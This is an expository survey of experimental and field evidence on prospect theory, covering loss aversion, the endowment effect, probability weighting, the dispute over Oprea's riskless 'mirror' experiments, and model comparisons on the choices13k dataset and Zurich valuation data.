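Loss aversion can also be tested with real goods instead of gambles. In 1990 Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to half of a class of 44 Cornell students and let them trade with the other half. Because the mugs were assigned at random, about half of the 22 should have changed hands, but the four rounds of trading produced only four, one, two and two trades. The median owner wanted about 5.25 dollars, while the median buyer would pay no more than 2.25 to 2.75. Unfamiliarity with the market does not explain the low number of trades, because the same students had earlier traded tokens redeemable for cash about as often as economic theory predicts.

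Owners may have asked for more than buyers offered because receiving the mug had made them slightly richer, or because buyers disliked parting with cash. A follow-up at Simon Fraser University addressed both possibilities by adding "choosers", who owned no mug and decided, at each price, whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Choosers faced the same final outcomes as owners, but the median owner wanted 7.12 dollars for the mug, while the median chooser valued it at 3.12, close to the buyers' 2.87. This is the endowment effect, in which people ask more for something they own than they would give to get it. Loss aversion explains it if owners treat giving up the mug as a loss and choosers treat getting it as a gain.

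In 2005, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler doubted that loss aversion explains why people ask more to sell a mug than they would pay to buy one. They trained participants thoroughly in the pricing procedure, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices disappeared. Their result suggests that some people, when asked for their lowest acceptable price, name a higher one, as they would at the start of a negotiation. The experiment doesn't show whether the training removed a misunderstanding or taught people to think of a mug as merchandise.

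At a sports-card show, John List gave each of 148 people one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Without an endowment effect, about half should accept. Dealers swapped about 45% of the time, and ordinary visitors 23%. Among the visitors, about 47% of those who usually made at least six trades a month swapped, compared with 7% of the less experienced.

People who feel little attachment to their possessions may be more likely to become traders, so the comparison alone does not prove that trading weakens the effect. List went back to some of the same people about a year later and found that those who had traded more were less reluctant to trade. A later experiment that induced people to trade also suggested that experience weakens the effect, but it is less clear how. Dealers may have learned to correct a mistake. Alternatively, Kőszegi and Rabin suggest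 that a dealer expects to part with her stock and so does not count a swap as a loss, in which case her λ could be as high as anyone else's.

### Estimates of λ

A 2024 meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues collected 607 estimates of the loss aversion coefficient, λ, from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. The average was 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. This average is a little below Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 and much better supported. The interval describes uncertainty about the average, and λ varies far more widely between individuals.

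Studies also calculate λ in different ways. Suppose someone will accept an even chance of losing $100 only if she could otherwise win at least $202, the median answer in the 1992 experiment. If value is proportional to money, her λ is 2.02. If the value curve has the usual exponent of 0.88, her λ falls to about 1.86, and adding the 1992 probability weights lowers it to about 1.72. Her behaviour is the same in all three calculations, so λ means little without the rest of the formula. Imai and colleagues therefore widened the exercise in 2025 to a meta-analysis of prospect theory's parameters in general.

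The choice of gambles also affects measured loss aversion. Researchers often offer a series of coin flips with gains of up to 40 dollars and losses of up to 20. In 2015, Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart suspected that this difference in range produced the loss aversion. If people judge an amount by its rank among the amounts they have recently seen, a 15-dollar loss looks large next to other losses of up to 20, while a 15-dollar gain looks small next to gains of up to 40. Walasek and Stewart found the usual loss aversion with these ranges, none when gains and losses had the same range, and the reverse, with λ below 1, when losses had the wider range.

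Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected in 2021 that the groups had seen different gambles, so λ could differ between them even if everyone followed the same rule. When they compared only the gambles that all the groups had seen, they found no evidence of a reversal. Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Stewart replied with further data in which the range did affect how often people accepted the same gamble. They also conceded that estimates of λ are not a reliable measure of loss aversion, which limits the reliability of any meta-analysis that combines them.

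David Gal and Derek Rucker argued more broadly in 2018 that the evidence does not support a general rule that losses outweigh gains, and that many supposed examples show only a preference for doing nothing. An owner who keeps her mug avoids both a loss and an action, so the standard mug experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Itamar Simonson and Ran Kivetz replied that loss aversion is real but depends on circumstances. Mrkva and colleagues supported that position in 2020 with five samples totalling 17,720 people. People with more knowledge and experience of the subject were less loss averse, but they were still loss averse on average. Car buyers who knew a lot about fuel economy, for instance, were less loss averse about it but not necessarily about other features.

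A single λ of about 2 is therefore a fair summary of what people do in typical experiments, but there is much weaker evidence that a person's λ stays the same from one decision to the next.

### Golfers, runners and taxi drivers

With field data, researchers do not choose the stakes or write the instructions, and the people they study are often experts. But researchers must guess what reference point those people use.

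Golf provides an obvious reference point. Each hole has a par, the number of strokes a good player should need, but tournaments reward only the total over all the holes, so a stroke is worth the same whether it saves par or earns a birdie (one stroke better than par). In a 2011 study, Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer examined more than 2.5 million laser-measured putts by professionals. Allowing for distance and other differences, players holed about 2 percentage points fewer birdie putts than par putts, and their birdie attempts tended to stop short. Pope and Schweitzer estimated that this adds roughly one stroke per 72-hole tournament. The pattern fits loss aversion, since a missed par putt produces a loss relative to par, while a missed birdie putt only forgoes a gain.

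A player attempting a par putt has often already putted once on that green and learned how the ball rolls, which would also make par putts more likely to go in than birdie putts. Pope and Schweitzer checked for this and still found a difference. The cause can't be determined from the putts alone. A golfer may dislike bogeys for their own sake and try harder to avoid them, or he may use par as a convenient guide to how well he is doing and forget that only the total counts.

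Marathon runners set their own targets. In 2017 Eric Allen, Patricia Dechow and colleagues studied nearly 9.8 million finishing times and found more than expected just under round numbers such as four hours, and fewer just over. Runners achieved this partly by planning their pace and partly by speeding up near the end. Nothing in a runner's body changes at four hours, so this is strong evidence that runners care about a reference point. It is weaker evidence for loss aversion. Finishing times would bunch if each minute mattered more to runners who missed their goal than to those who beat it, but also if runners got a fixed amount of extra satisfaction from beating four hours and otherwise valued every minute equally. A few runners also aim for a particular time because they need it to qualify for another race.

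The most persistent dispute is over how New York taxi drivers, who rent a cab for a shift, decide when to stop working. Hourly earnings vary from day to day, and a driver who wants the most money for the least work should drive longer on good days. Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock and colleagues reported in 1997 that many did the opposite. In two of three samples of trip sheets, hours fell significantly as hourly earnings rose. Inexperienced drivers had an average elasticity of about −1, meaning they worked about 10% less on days when hourly earnings were 10% higher. Camerer and colleagues proposed that drivers aim for a daily income and go home once they reach it.

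Errors in recorded hours could produce part of that relationship, because researchers compute hourly earnings by dividing income by hours. If a driver earns 160 dollars in eight hours but his trip sheet shows ten, he appears to have worked longer for a lower wage. Camerer and his co-authors tried to correct for this by using other drivers' earnings on the same day. In 2005, Henry Farber instead studied what made a driver more likely to stop after each trip. In his 593 trip sheets from 21 drivers, the hours already worked predicted stopping well, but the money already earned did not. Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng reanalysed his data in 2011 with a version of Kőszegi and Rabin's model and found evidence that drivers had targets for both hours and income, based on what they would normally expect.

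Electronic meters later provided much larger samples. Using records of every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013, Farber found in 2015 that most drivers worked longer when earnings were higher. He calculated that only about an eighth of the variation in daily earnings was unexpected. If the reference point is an expectation, only that eighth can produce gains and losses, so loss aversion could have at most a small effect on hours. He also found that new drivers who were worse at adjusting their hours to earnings were more likely to quit, while those who stayed soon improved.

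In 2021, Neil Thakral and Linh Tô showed why both sides could find support in the data by looking at when in the shift drivers earned their money. A driver who has just earned more than usual is more likely to stop, but the same extra money earned early in the shift has much less effect. A driver who cares only about total income and total hours should respond the same way in both cases. Thakral and Tô suggest that the driver's target rises to include unexpected earnings, but only after some hours, so by the end of the shift only recent extra earnings still feel like a gain. The model fits well, but it relies on a changing expectation that nobody observes directly. An analyst who fits such a model to one record of stopping times could easily mistake a slow adjustment of the target for weak loss aversion.

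### A direct test of cumulative weighting

In 2020, Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger tested whether the weight people give a prize depends on its rank. A gamble might offer a 40% chance of X dollars, a 30% chance of Y and a 30% chance of Z, where Z is the smallest prize. When Y is the largest prize, the 1992 formula gives it a weight of 0.32. If X rises from just below Y to just above it, the weight on Y drops to 0.16 because Y is now the second-largest prize, while the weight on Z stays at 0.47. Under the formula, a person should now give up only about half as much of Z for an extra dollar of Y, even though the probabilities are the same and X has barely changed.

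Bernheim and Sprenger asked people how much of payoff Z they would give up as payoff X crossed payoff Y, and found that the amount barely changed. The usual parameters implied a change about ten times larger than any they observed. People were still weighting probabilities, because the weights changed when the probabilities did.

The 1979 version of the theory, which ignores rank, also failed, because it predicts choices of plainly worse gambles that people did not make. Bernheim and Sprenger suggested that people dislike gambles with many different outcomes because they are complicated. Mohammed Abdellaoui, Peter Wakker and colleagues argued in reply that the experiment had measured the shortcuts people use in a confusing task, not their preferences, and that the effect of rank reappears with a clearer procedure.

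Experiments on other tasks give some support to the idea that people dislike complexity. De Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues (2025), in *Caution in the Face of Complexity*, found that people undervalue options they find complex, whether the complexity comes from updating beliefs, judging a picture or a gamble whose prize is another gamble. Expected utility could not explain this, even allowing for risk aversion and mistaken beliefs. The effect was stronger in people who disliked unknown probabilities and who found the task complex.

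### Prospect theory without risk

If complexity alone makes people cautious, it might also produce the patterns that economists attribute to attitudes to risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk from the task and keeping the rest. He described each gamble as 100 boxes of money. In one task, 90 boxes held 25 dollars each and 10 were empty. Under the lottery rule, a participant received the contents of one randomly chosen box. Under the "mirror" rule, she received the average of all 100 boxes, which is 22.50 dollars for certain. Each participant went down a list of rising sure amounts and marked the point where she began to prefer the money to the boxes. Under the mirror rule, any answer other than the average costs her money, whatever her attitude to risk.

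The 184 people in the main experiment showed what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern when they valued lotteries. They paid too much for a small chance of winning and too little for a large one, and with losses both tendencies reversed. On average, the pattern was 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, even though mirrors have no probabilities and the usual explanation for the pattern is probability weighting.

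Two further tasks measured loss aversion. Half the boxes held a loss of 10 dollars (15 in the second task), and the other half held a gain that increased with each line of the list. In the lottery version, participants faced a coin flip between the loss and the gain, and their choices implied a λ of between 1.5 and almost 2. The mirror version paid a certain sum instead. With a loss of 10 dollars and a gain of 14, for example, it paid 2 dollars, so even a person with a λ of 1.5 would lose nothing by accepting. Participants still tended to turn such offers down, and this apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong as in the lotteries.

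People who departed further from the average in mirrors also did so in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed the patterns in lotteries alone, which is what a pure theory of risk preferences would predict for everyone. Oprea made the sums easier by using four boxes instead of 100, but little changed. Changing how he asked for valuations had about four times the effect of removing the risk. The patterns were stronger among people who gave hurried or inconsistent answers, and among those who scored low on a short reasoning test. He concluded that much of what economists call probability weighting and loss aversion consists of rough guesses by people who find careful valuation too much trouble.

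The results were weaker in a group of 113 university students playing for five times as much money. Among these students, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, while loss aversion was only 54% as strong. Oprea acknowledged that the gap between mirrors and lotteries might be a sign of real loss aversion. He also pointed out that risk can make a problem harder to think about, which would produce the same gap without any dislike of losing.

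### Were the participants confused?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025, and Simonsohn set out their main objection on the research blog Data Colada. Before the valuations, participants answered four multiple-choice questions about how a lottery paid and four about a mirror, and 75% of them made at least one error. Among the 25% who made none, the median valuation of each mirror was at or close to its true value, while the median lottery valuation followed prospect theory. In Oprea's studies, 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 90% chance of 25 dollars below a 10% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

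Random answers can imitate the fourfold pattern. Suppose four people in five correctly value 10% of 25 dollars at 2.50, and the fifth picks an amount between 0 and 25 at random. The average valuation is then 4.50, which looks like overweighting of a small probability. For 90% of 25 dollars, the average is 20.50 instead of 22.50, which looks like underweighting of a large one. The median is correct in both cases. Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, summarised a later version of the critique, according to which noise also explains the correlation between mirrors and lotteries, because people who answer one carelessly also answer the other carelessly.

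Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the switch from averages to medians produced their result. Even among participants with no errors, the average valuation of every mirror deviated from its true value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation with lotteries was about as strong. Participants who made only one or two errors also showed the patterns at the median. He added that he had written the questions to teach the rules, and that errors became rarer as people went through them. Excluding everyone who made even one mistake therefore removes many people who understood the task by the time it began.

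He also reported that about 75% of all departures from the true values went in prospect theory's direction, whether or not he excluded the people who had made errors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random answers would lean that way at least as often. Someone answering at random between 0 and 25 dollars would overvalue the 10% mirror nine times out of ten and the 25% mirror three times out of four. According to Data Colada, 12.4% of the participants with no errors still gave incoherent answers, and a group of that size can shift the average without moving the median. Oprea has shown that the errors lean in one direction, but the true values lie off the centre of the response scale, which is enough to explain much of that lean.

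Other experiments give conflicting results on how similarly people treat mirrors and lotteries. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made simple choices between two options and treated mirrors and lotteries almost alike. Wu found large differences in his own experiment of this kind, where random answers cannot create the pattern. His participants took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones in lotteries, though only half took the 10% gamble. They showed no such difference in mirrors. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* reports that 55% of people valued 90 boxes of $25 less than 10 such boxes, a far higher rate than Data Colada's. It also reports that these people's random choices produced most of the anomalies in mirrors.

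Oprea and Simonsohn disagree partly about words. When a participant does not bother to work out a value and marks the middle of the list, Oprea calls it a response to complexity and Simonsohn calls it measurement error. Both accept that such answers can look like the behavior prospect theory predicts. They differ on whether such answers also explain the results of earlier experiments. The rate of incoherent answers counts against Oprea on this point, because if people in those experiments were much less confused, confusion cannot explain as much of what they did.

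### Checking what people understood

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) checked comprehension on every task, so they did not need to discard people for early mistakes. Their experiments had more than 4,000 participants. In the risky tasks, people chose between a sure amount and a gamble that paid 30 dollars or nothing. The sure amount was one dollar above the gamble's average in half the tasks and one dollar below it in the other half, so someone who cared only about averages would take the sure amount in 50% of tasks. Riskless versions replaced the gamble with a formula for a fixed payment, such as 0.8 × 30 dollars.

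At first the results resembled Oprea's. People chose the sure amount in 76% of risky tasks and its counterpart in 64% of riskless ones. They also chose the riskier option more often when both chances of winning were divided by five. This is the violation of independence that probability weighting is meant to explain, and people made a similar shift in the riskless tasks.

Before each choice, some participants filled in a table giving the chance of drawing each ticket and what it paid. In riskless tasks, 97% of choices with a correct table picked the larger payment, against 65% of those with an incorrect one. In risky tasks, people were more cautious when their table was correct, taking the sure amount 75% of the time, against 67% when it was incorrect. When the comparison was limited to tasks that people had understood, both patterns shrank sharply in the riskless tasks but remained strong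 in the risky ones. Bernheim and colleagues therefore find little reason to treat ordinary risk aversion as a miscalculation.

The paper acknowledges limits to its method. About a quarter of the wrong choices in riskless tasks came with a correct table, so understanding the options does not guarantee a good decision. In tasks where only one option required a calculation, people who made this kind of error chose the other option 68% of the time. They seem to have doubted their arithmetic and preferred the number they could read without calculating, which is close to Oprea's idea. The experiment is good evidence about risk aversion and probability weighting, but its gambles contained no losses, so it does not test whether loss aversion (λ) persists once people understand their options.

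In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) thinks that Oprea's basic finding will probably hold up in better experiments, and that it would support prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never limited their principles to risk. In 1979 they drew these principles from perception, noting that people judge brightness and temperature by comparison with what they are used to, and they based the shape of the value curve partly on riskless judgements. They also wrote that departures from expected utility must lead to unacceptable consequences. Wakker sees complexity as one reason people weight probabilities and losses as they do, and holds that finding a cause for a pattern does not refute it. In his *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea likewise denies that his paper rejects prospect theory, which he regards as a description of behaviour whose meaning was always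 uncertain.

The theory could therefore describe choices correctly even if Oprea is right about their cause. One person may refuse an even chance of winning 110 dollars or losing 100 because they dread the loss. Another may refuse it because they glanced at two similar numbers and decided that working out the bet was not worth the effort. That choice gives both people the same λ. They would choose differently if somebody explained the bet to them slowly and offered it again, or turned it into a mirror that pays 5 dollars for certain.

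## How much accuracy the extra complexity buys in large choice datasets

Most tests of prospect theory use gambles that researchers chose because simple utility functions mispredict them. These tests can show that reference points or probability weighting affect some choices, but not how often a model without them would mispredict ordinary choices. To estimate that, researchers fit simpler and richer models to the same large set of choices and compare their predictions on choices not used for fitting.

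### Nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reported what was then the largest experiment on risky choice. Its dataset, usually called choices13k, contains 9,831 problems, in each of which people chose between two gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities. The largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300 problems.

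Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network to learn a utility function from about 9,000 problems, then tested the result on the remaining 1,000 or so. A neural network can approximate almost any smooth curve, so they did not need to choose a formula in advance. They built four main kinds of model, each with fewer constraints than the one before.

- **Expected utility.** A network learns how much each payoff is worth. The model multiplies these values by the stated probabilities and adds them up.
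- **Prospect theory.** A second network learns how much weight each probability gets.
- **Independent values.** The network may combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way, but the other gamble cannot affect the result.
- **Context dependence.** The network takes in both gambles at once, so the attraction of each can depend on the other.

A model's prediction counts as correct if it matches the gamble most people chose. By this measure, learned expected utility was 81.41% accurate, and adding probability weighting raised this to 82.33%. The context-dependent network reached 84.81%. Per 1,000 problems, probability weighting corrects a net of about nine predictions. The two remaining steps, combining payoffs and probabilities freely and then letting the value of each gamble depend on the other, together correct about 25 more.

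Even a perfect model could not reach 100% accuracy, because the observed majorities depend partly on chance. If 55% of the population would choose the first gamble and 50 people face the problem, most of the 50 will choose the second gamble about one time in five. So a rise of one percentage point may be a larger share of the possible improvement than it seems.

### Where loss aversion enters these models

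The rise in accuracy from 81.41% for expected utility to 82.33% for prospect theory comes from probability weighting alone, so it doesn't measure the value of everything Kahneman and Tversky added. The "expected utility" model in this comparison applies its utility curve to payoffs rather than total wealth, which already gives it a reference point at zero. The curve the network learned also treats losses differently from gains, so the 81.41% already largely includes the effect of any loss aversion in the data.

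To measure what loss aversion contributes, a researcher would have to compare this curve with one that treats gains and losses of equal size alike. Measuring what the reference point contributes would require a curve over each person's wealth. The sequence of models that Peterson and colleagues report includes neither of these curves.

The learned probability curve gives extra weight to medium and low probabilities, but much less than earlier studies had estimated. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to their wider range of problems. They also tried the cumulative version of prospect theory, in which the weight of a payoff depends on its rank. It did better than the version without ranks when they trained both on a few hundred problems, as earlier researchers had to, and slightly worse with thousands. One possible reason it did worse is that the cumulative version never gives a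 gamble a higher value than one that is better in every respect, and people in this experiment sometimes chose the worse gamble. Bernheim and Sprenger's direct test had also found little sign that a payoff's rank affects its weight.

### What context adds

The largest gain in accuracy came from letting the two gambles affect each other, so Peterson and colleagues tested which information produced it. They went back to a model that multiplies utilities by weights and let the utility of each payoff depend on other parts of the problem. Adding the other payoffs in the same gamble helped only slightly. Adding the payoffs in both gambles helped a lot, and adding the probabilities made little further difference. This fits Walasek and Stewart's idea that people judge an amount by comparing it with others they have seen.

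Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model, which they call a mixture of theories. It has two utility curves, one symmetric and one that shows loss aversion, and two probability curves, one a straight line and one that overweights low probabilities. Small networks take both gambles as input and set how much of each curve to use. When every payoff in one gamble is higher than every payoff in the other, the model does not use the curves and instead predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse gamble. Its accuracy was 84.15%, close to that of the unconstrained network, and it needed less data.

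In this model, loss aversion appears in some problems and not in others, so a single loss-aversion parameter λ can only average over these cases. The best predictors of which utility curve applied were the largest payoff, the smallest payoff and how widely the payoffs varied. After adjustment to each participant's choices, the mixture model also had a slightly lower average squared error (0.058) than the best standard formula of prospect theory (0.063).

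Part of the gain from context may come from careless participants. The context-dependent network differed most from the classic theories on problems where one gamble was plainly better and on problems that set a likely loss against great uncertainty. In 2024, Tobias Thomas, Dominik Straub and colleagues examined the first kind and found that choices in choices13k were consistently nearer to 50–50 than they should be when one gamble is better in every respect. They suspected that the online participants were answering more randomly than people in a laboratory.

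A network trained on choices from a laboratory study, combined with a model of random error, predicted choices13k better than any other model that had not been trained on that dataset. This is good evidence that random error accounts for some of what looked like a new theory of choice. For example, if 15% of participants click at random, at least 7% of all participants will choose a gamble paying 5 or 9 dollars over one paying 10 or 20, and a model with a special rule for such problems will fit better than one without.

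Peterson and colleagues had replicated their main findings with 1,000 problems and a new group of participants, but if the new participants were equally careless, the same noise would appear in both datasets. However, noise doesn't obviously explain why the payoffs of one gamble would change the value of the other when neither is plainly better. The disagreement resembles the one between Oprea and Simonsohn, because a richer function can gain accuracy by describing mistakes.

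### Accuracy and the length of the formula

Neural networks can show how accurately choices can be predicted, but their thousands of parameters make it hard to measure how much complexity that accuracy requires. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, Hong, Fan and Wang (2026) searched for short formulas instead. Their program combines and mutates formulas over many generations, with a language model suggesting improvements, and keeps those that predict better than any formula of the same length or shorter. A formula's length is the number of operations, variables and constants it contains. To check the method, they ran it on choices13k.

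| Size | What the formula contains | Accuracy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A constant | 50.4% | 0.0488 |
| 10 | The expected value of each gamble | 77.2% | 0.0256 |
| 14 | Payoffs raised to a power | 81.3% | 0.0221 |
| 18 | Payoffs and probabilities raised to powers | 82.0% | 0.0208 |
| 30 | Payoffs raised to a power, with a more flexible probability curve | 82.4% | 0.0200 |
| 38 | Two comparisons of the gambles, each with its own powers | 81.1% | 0.0190 |

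Squared error here is the average squared gap between the predicted and observed shares of people who choose a gamble. An error of 0.0256 means predictions typically miss by about 16 percentage points, and 0.0190 means about 14.

Expected value alone accounts for 78% of the reduction in squared error from the constant formula to the longest one, and applying a nonlinear function to the payoffs raises this to 90%. The two formulas with probability weighting reach 94% and 97%, although the second is more than twice as long as the formula without weighting.

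The longest formula has the lowest squared error but is less accurate than three shorter ones. This can happen because accuracy doesn't measure how close a prediction was. If 51% of people chose the first gamble, a prediction of 70% counts as right and a prediction of 49% counts as wrong, although 49% is much closer. Getting the majority right may matter most for an assistant that has to guess one person's next choice, but a researcher estimating a utility function gets much of the information from the size of the majority.

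The size-30 formula, which Hong and colleagues describe as a rediscovery of prospect theory, lacks λ, the extra weight that prospect theory puts on losses. All the power curves in the table give a gain and a loss of equal size values that differ only in sign. The program kept no formula with an extra weight on losses, which is weak evidence that a constant λ adds little to these predictions. The evidence is weak because the search tries only some of the possible formulas and may miss an improvement that requires several new pieces at once.

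Unlike prospect theory, the formulas also give each gamble its own exponents, so 10 dollars can be worth more in the first gamble than in the second. They can therefore predict that a person will prefer one of two identical gambles. In choices13k the second gamble can have more possible payoffs than the first, so the separate exponents may reflect how people feel about complicated gambles.

Hong and colleagues point out that their formula's 82.4% accuracy is higher than the 82.33% that Peterson and colleagues obtained with neural networks. The difference is less than one problem in 1,000, and Hong and colleagues report using 8,931 problems instead of 9,831, so it is too small to be meaningful. A one-line formula did about as well as the networks, which is more informative than the small difference between them.

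Their own experiment suggests that such formulas can predict choices well without describing how people think. They asked 2,640 people to choose which of two customers should receive a promotion. Each customer had some chance of buying, the promotion raised that chance, and participants earned more if more customers bought. About half the participants saw only these chances. To apply prospect theory, they would have had to work out the probabilities of zero, one and two sales under each choice, which few people could do in their heads. Prospect theory nevertheless had the lowest squared error of the standard models, at 0.0401. A short formula that used only the customers' chances of buying had a lower error, 0.0330.

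### Completeness and restrictiveness

An accuracy of 82% is hard to judge without knowing what the best possible model could achieve, or how well the same model would have fitted quite different behaviour. Economists have a measure for each. Completeness is the share of the predictable variation in behaviour that a model captures, and restrictiveness is how much conceivable behaviour it rules out. (The first has nothing to do with the axiom of the same name in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.)

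Completeness compares a model's error with that of a simple baseline and that of the best possible prediction:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{baseline error}-\text{model error}}{\text{baseline error}-\text{best possible error}}$$

For example, an experiment in Zurich in 2003 offered a 95% chance of 20 Swiss francs and otherwise nothing. The 179 participants each named the sure amount they would accept instead, and the average was 15.16 francs. No single prediction can do better than this average, though it still misses most individual answers. Someone who knew only the two prizes might guess the midpoint, 10 francs. Expected value gives 19 francs. This reduces the squared distance from the average from 26.6 to 14.7, so expected value is about 45% complete for this gamble, with the midpoint as the baseline. Cumulative prospect theory with the median parameter estimates from 1992 gives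 15.37 francs and is more than 99% complete.

A utility curve could match this one answer too. If utility is the payoff raised to the power 0.185, the gamble is worth 15.16 francs. But under the same curve, an even chance of winning 20 francs is worth less than half a franc, and hardly anyone would sell it for that little. The curve has only one parameter, so fitting it to the first gamble fixes its prediction for the second.

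By contrast, a probability-weighting curve with two parameters can match any pair of answers to these two gambles, as long as people value the 95% chance more than the 50% chance. It rules out only answers that defy common sense, so its restrictiveness on these gambles is zero.

With more gambles, the calculation requires invented data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, used 25 gambles over gains, taken from the research project that ran the Zurich experiment. They first fitted prospect theory to 8,906 real valuations. The squared error was 98.32 for the expected-value baseline, 63.75 for prospect theory and 61.87 for the best possible prediction. Prospect theory was therefore 95% complete, meaning that it achieved 95% of the possible reduction in error.

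They then generated 100 sets of valuations at random, requiring only that each valuation lie between the gamble's two prizes and that a better gamble never have a lower valuation than a worse one. When they fitted prospect theory to these sets, its error averaged 29% of the baseline's. This average, 0.29, is the theory's restrictiveness, and it means that prospect theory was on average 71% complete on the random data.

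The 95% is therefore less impressive than it looks, although the model still fits real people's choices better than random ones. Fudenberg and colleagues repeated both calculations for versions of the model with fewer adjustable parameters.

| Adjustable parameters | Completeness on real data | Average completeness on invented data |
|---|---|---|
| Utility exponent only (expected utility) | 18% | 19% |
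| Utility exponent and one weighting parameter | 84% | 57% |
| Two weighting parameters | 91% | 51% |
| Utility exponent and two weighting parameters | 95% | 71% |

Expected utility fits the choices of invented people about as well as those of real people, so in this experiment the curved utility function captured nothing specific to human behaviour. The version with two weighting parameters and no utility curve has the largest gap in completeness between real and invented data. Adding the curve raises completeness by 4 points on real data and 20 on invented data, which suggests that it mostly adds flexibility. Two of these versions have the same number of parameters but differ in how much they rule out, so the number of parameters is not a reliable measure of restrictiveness.

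The 71% depends on the distribution of invented valuations and the gambles used. When Fudenberg and colleagues generated the valuations from slightly different distributions, restrictiveness varied from 0.17 to 0.41. With three-outcome gambles from Bernheim and Sprenger's experiment, it was 0.50, because the theory can be wrong in more ways when a gamble has more outcomes.

### Why the datasets disagree about probability weighting

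Probability weighting improves predictions enormously in the Zurich valuation data but only modestly in choices13k, partly because the two results are reported on different scales. If expected value is the baseline and the longest formula that Hong and colleagues found is treated as the best possible model, expected utility is about 53% complete on choices13k and the size-30 formula about 85%. These percentages are too high, because better predictions than the longest formula's surely exist. Even so, a curved utility function accounts for much more of the improvement over expected value in choices13k than in the Zurich data.

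The type of task probably matters too. In the valuation experiments, participants give an amount between two prizes, and careless answers can look like probability weighting, as critics of Oprea's experiment pointed out. Careless choices between two gambles do not create this pattern. So even if probability weighting has a high completeness score on valuations, it may not improve predictions of choices as much.

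None of these completeness figures measures loss aversion. The gambles in the main set offer only gains, and those in a companion set offer only losses, where the loss-aversion parameter λ cancels out. The evidence that prospect theory is nearly complete therefore supports its probability curve, and an AI developer could not cite it to justify setting λ to 2.25 in a model of a user.

### Using parameters from earlier studies

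Fudenberg and colleagues tested their models on held-out valuations but estimated the parameters from the same experiment. Someone predicting the choices of new people often has no such data and must use parameters estimated in earlier work. Einsiedler's working paper *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (November 2026) measures how much accuracy this loses.

Einsiedler used the 25 gain gambles and 179 participants from Zurich. Prospect theory's parameters were drawn at random from a distribution based on earlier estimates, mainly the meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues, instead of being fitted to the participants' answers. Einsiedler scored each draw separately and averaged the scores. The baseline was the midpoint between the prizes, which is easier to beat than expected value.

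With fitted parameters, prospect theory was 97% complete, expected utility 62% and plain expected value 49%. Expected utility's 62% is far higher than the 18% that Fudenberg and colleagues reported, mostly because the baseline was easier to beat. With parameters from the literature, prospect theory fell to 64% and expected utility to 52%, so prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness and expected utility 85%. Prospect theory's lead shrank from 36 points to 12, and the two scores behind that smaller lead had standard errors of 5 and 7 points.

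Much of the richer function's practical advantage therefore depends on having data about the people whose choices it predicts. This is unsurprising, since a model with three parameters has more values that could be wrong when they are estimated from other people.

The method penalizes theories whose parameters vary from study to study, because it scores each draw separately. Einsiedler also drew parameters evenly from a wide range. Individual draws did worse than the midpoint for both theories, but the average of the prospect-theory predictions was 81% complete, compared with 30% for expected utility. An analyst who averages many plausible versions of prospect theory can therefore predict quite well without knowing the right parameters, because the theory's general shape is informative even when a single draw predicts badly.

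The results were different when the same 179 people valued 25 gambles over losses. Prospect theory was 98% complete when fitted to these answers, but with parameters from the literature it scored −29%, which is worse than guessing the midpoint. Expected utility scored −51%. Earlier studies mostly find that people become less sensitive as losses grow, but fitting these answers required the opposite, with an exponent of about 1.4. Einsiedler traces this mainly to the two largest gambles, where people were more cautious than the usual value curve predicts. Because errors are measured in francs and then squared, a few large gambles can dominate the result.

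When gains and losses counted equally, expected value, which has no parameters, was 44% complete, compared with 17% for prospect theory and 1% for expected utility, both with borrowed parameters. This result comes from one group of participants and may not hold elsewhere, but it shows the risk of copying exponents from a published table.

### Predicting how people differ

All these scores concern the average answer to each gamble. Averages hide the differences between people, which matter for an assistant that serves one person at a time. Einsiedler therefore also tested whether each theory could reproduce the spread of answers. The baseline was a guess that every amount between the prizes is equally likely.

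A single fitted version of prospect theory was 29% complete, because it predicts that everyone gives the same answer. When parameters could vary between people, the best-fitting mixture reached 89%. The best mixture of expected-utility maximisers reached 19%, because changing the curvature of utility produces much less variety than people show. Prospect theory reached 70% without any fitting to the new group, using parameters for two types of people from each of two other samples, in Zurich and Beijing. Expected utility scored −6% with a comparable set of types.

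This is the paper's strongest evidence for the richer function, but answers may differ because each person answers erratically rather than because people value gambles differently. When Einsiedler gave everyone the same version of prospect theory and added random response errors, the score rose to as much as 90%, compared with 94% for a mixture of different people with the same errors. Testing one gamble at a time cannot separate these explanations. Repeating questions to the same person could, because random errors, unlike stable differences, usually would not recur.

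### Moving to new experiments

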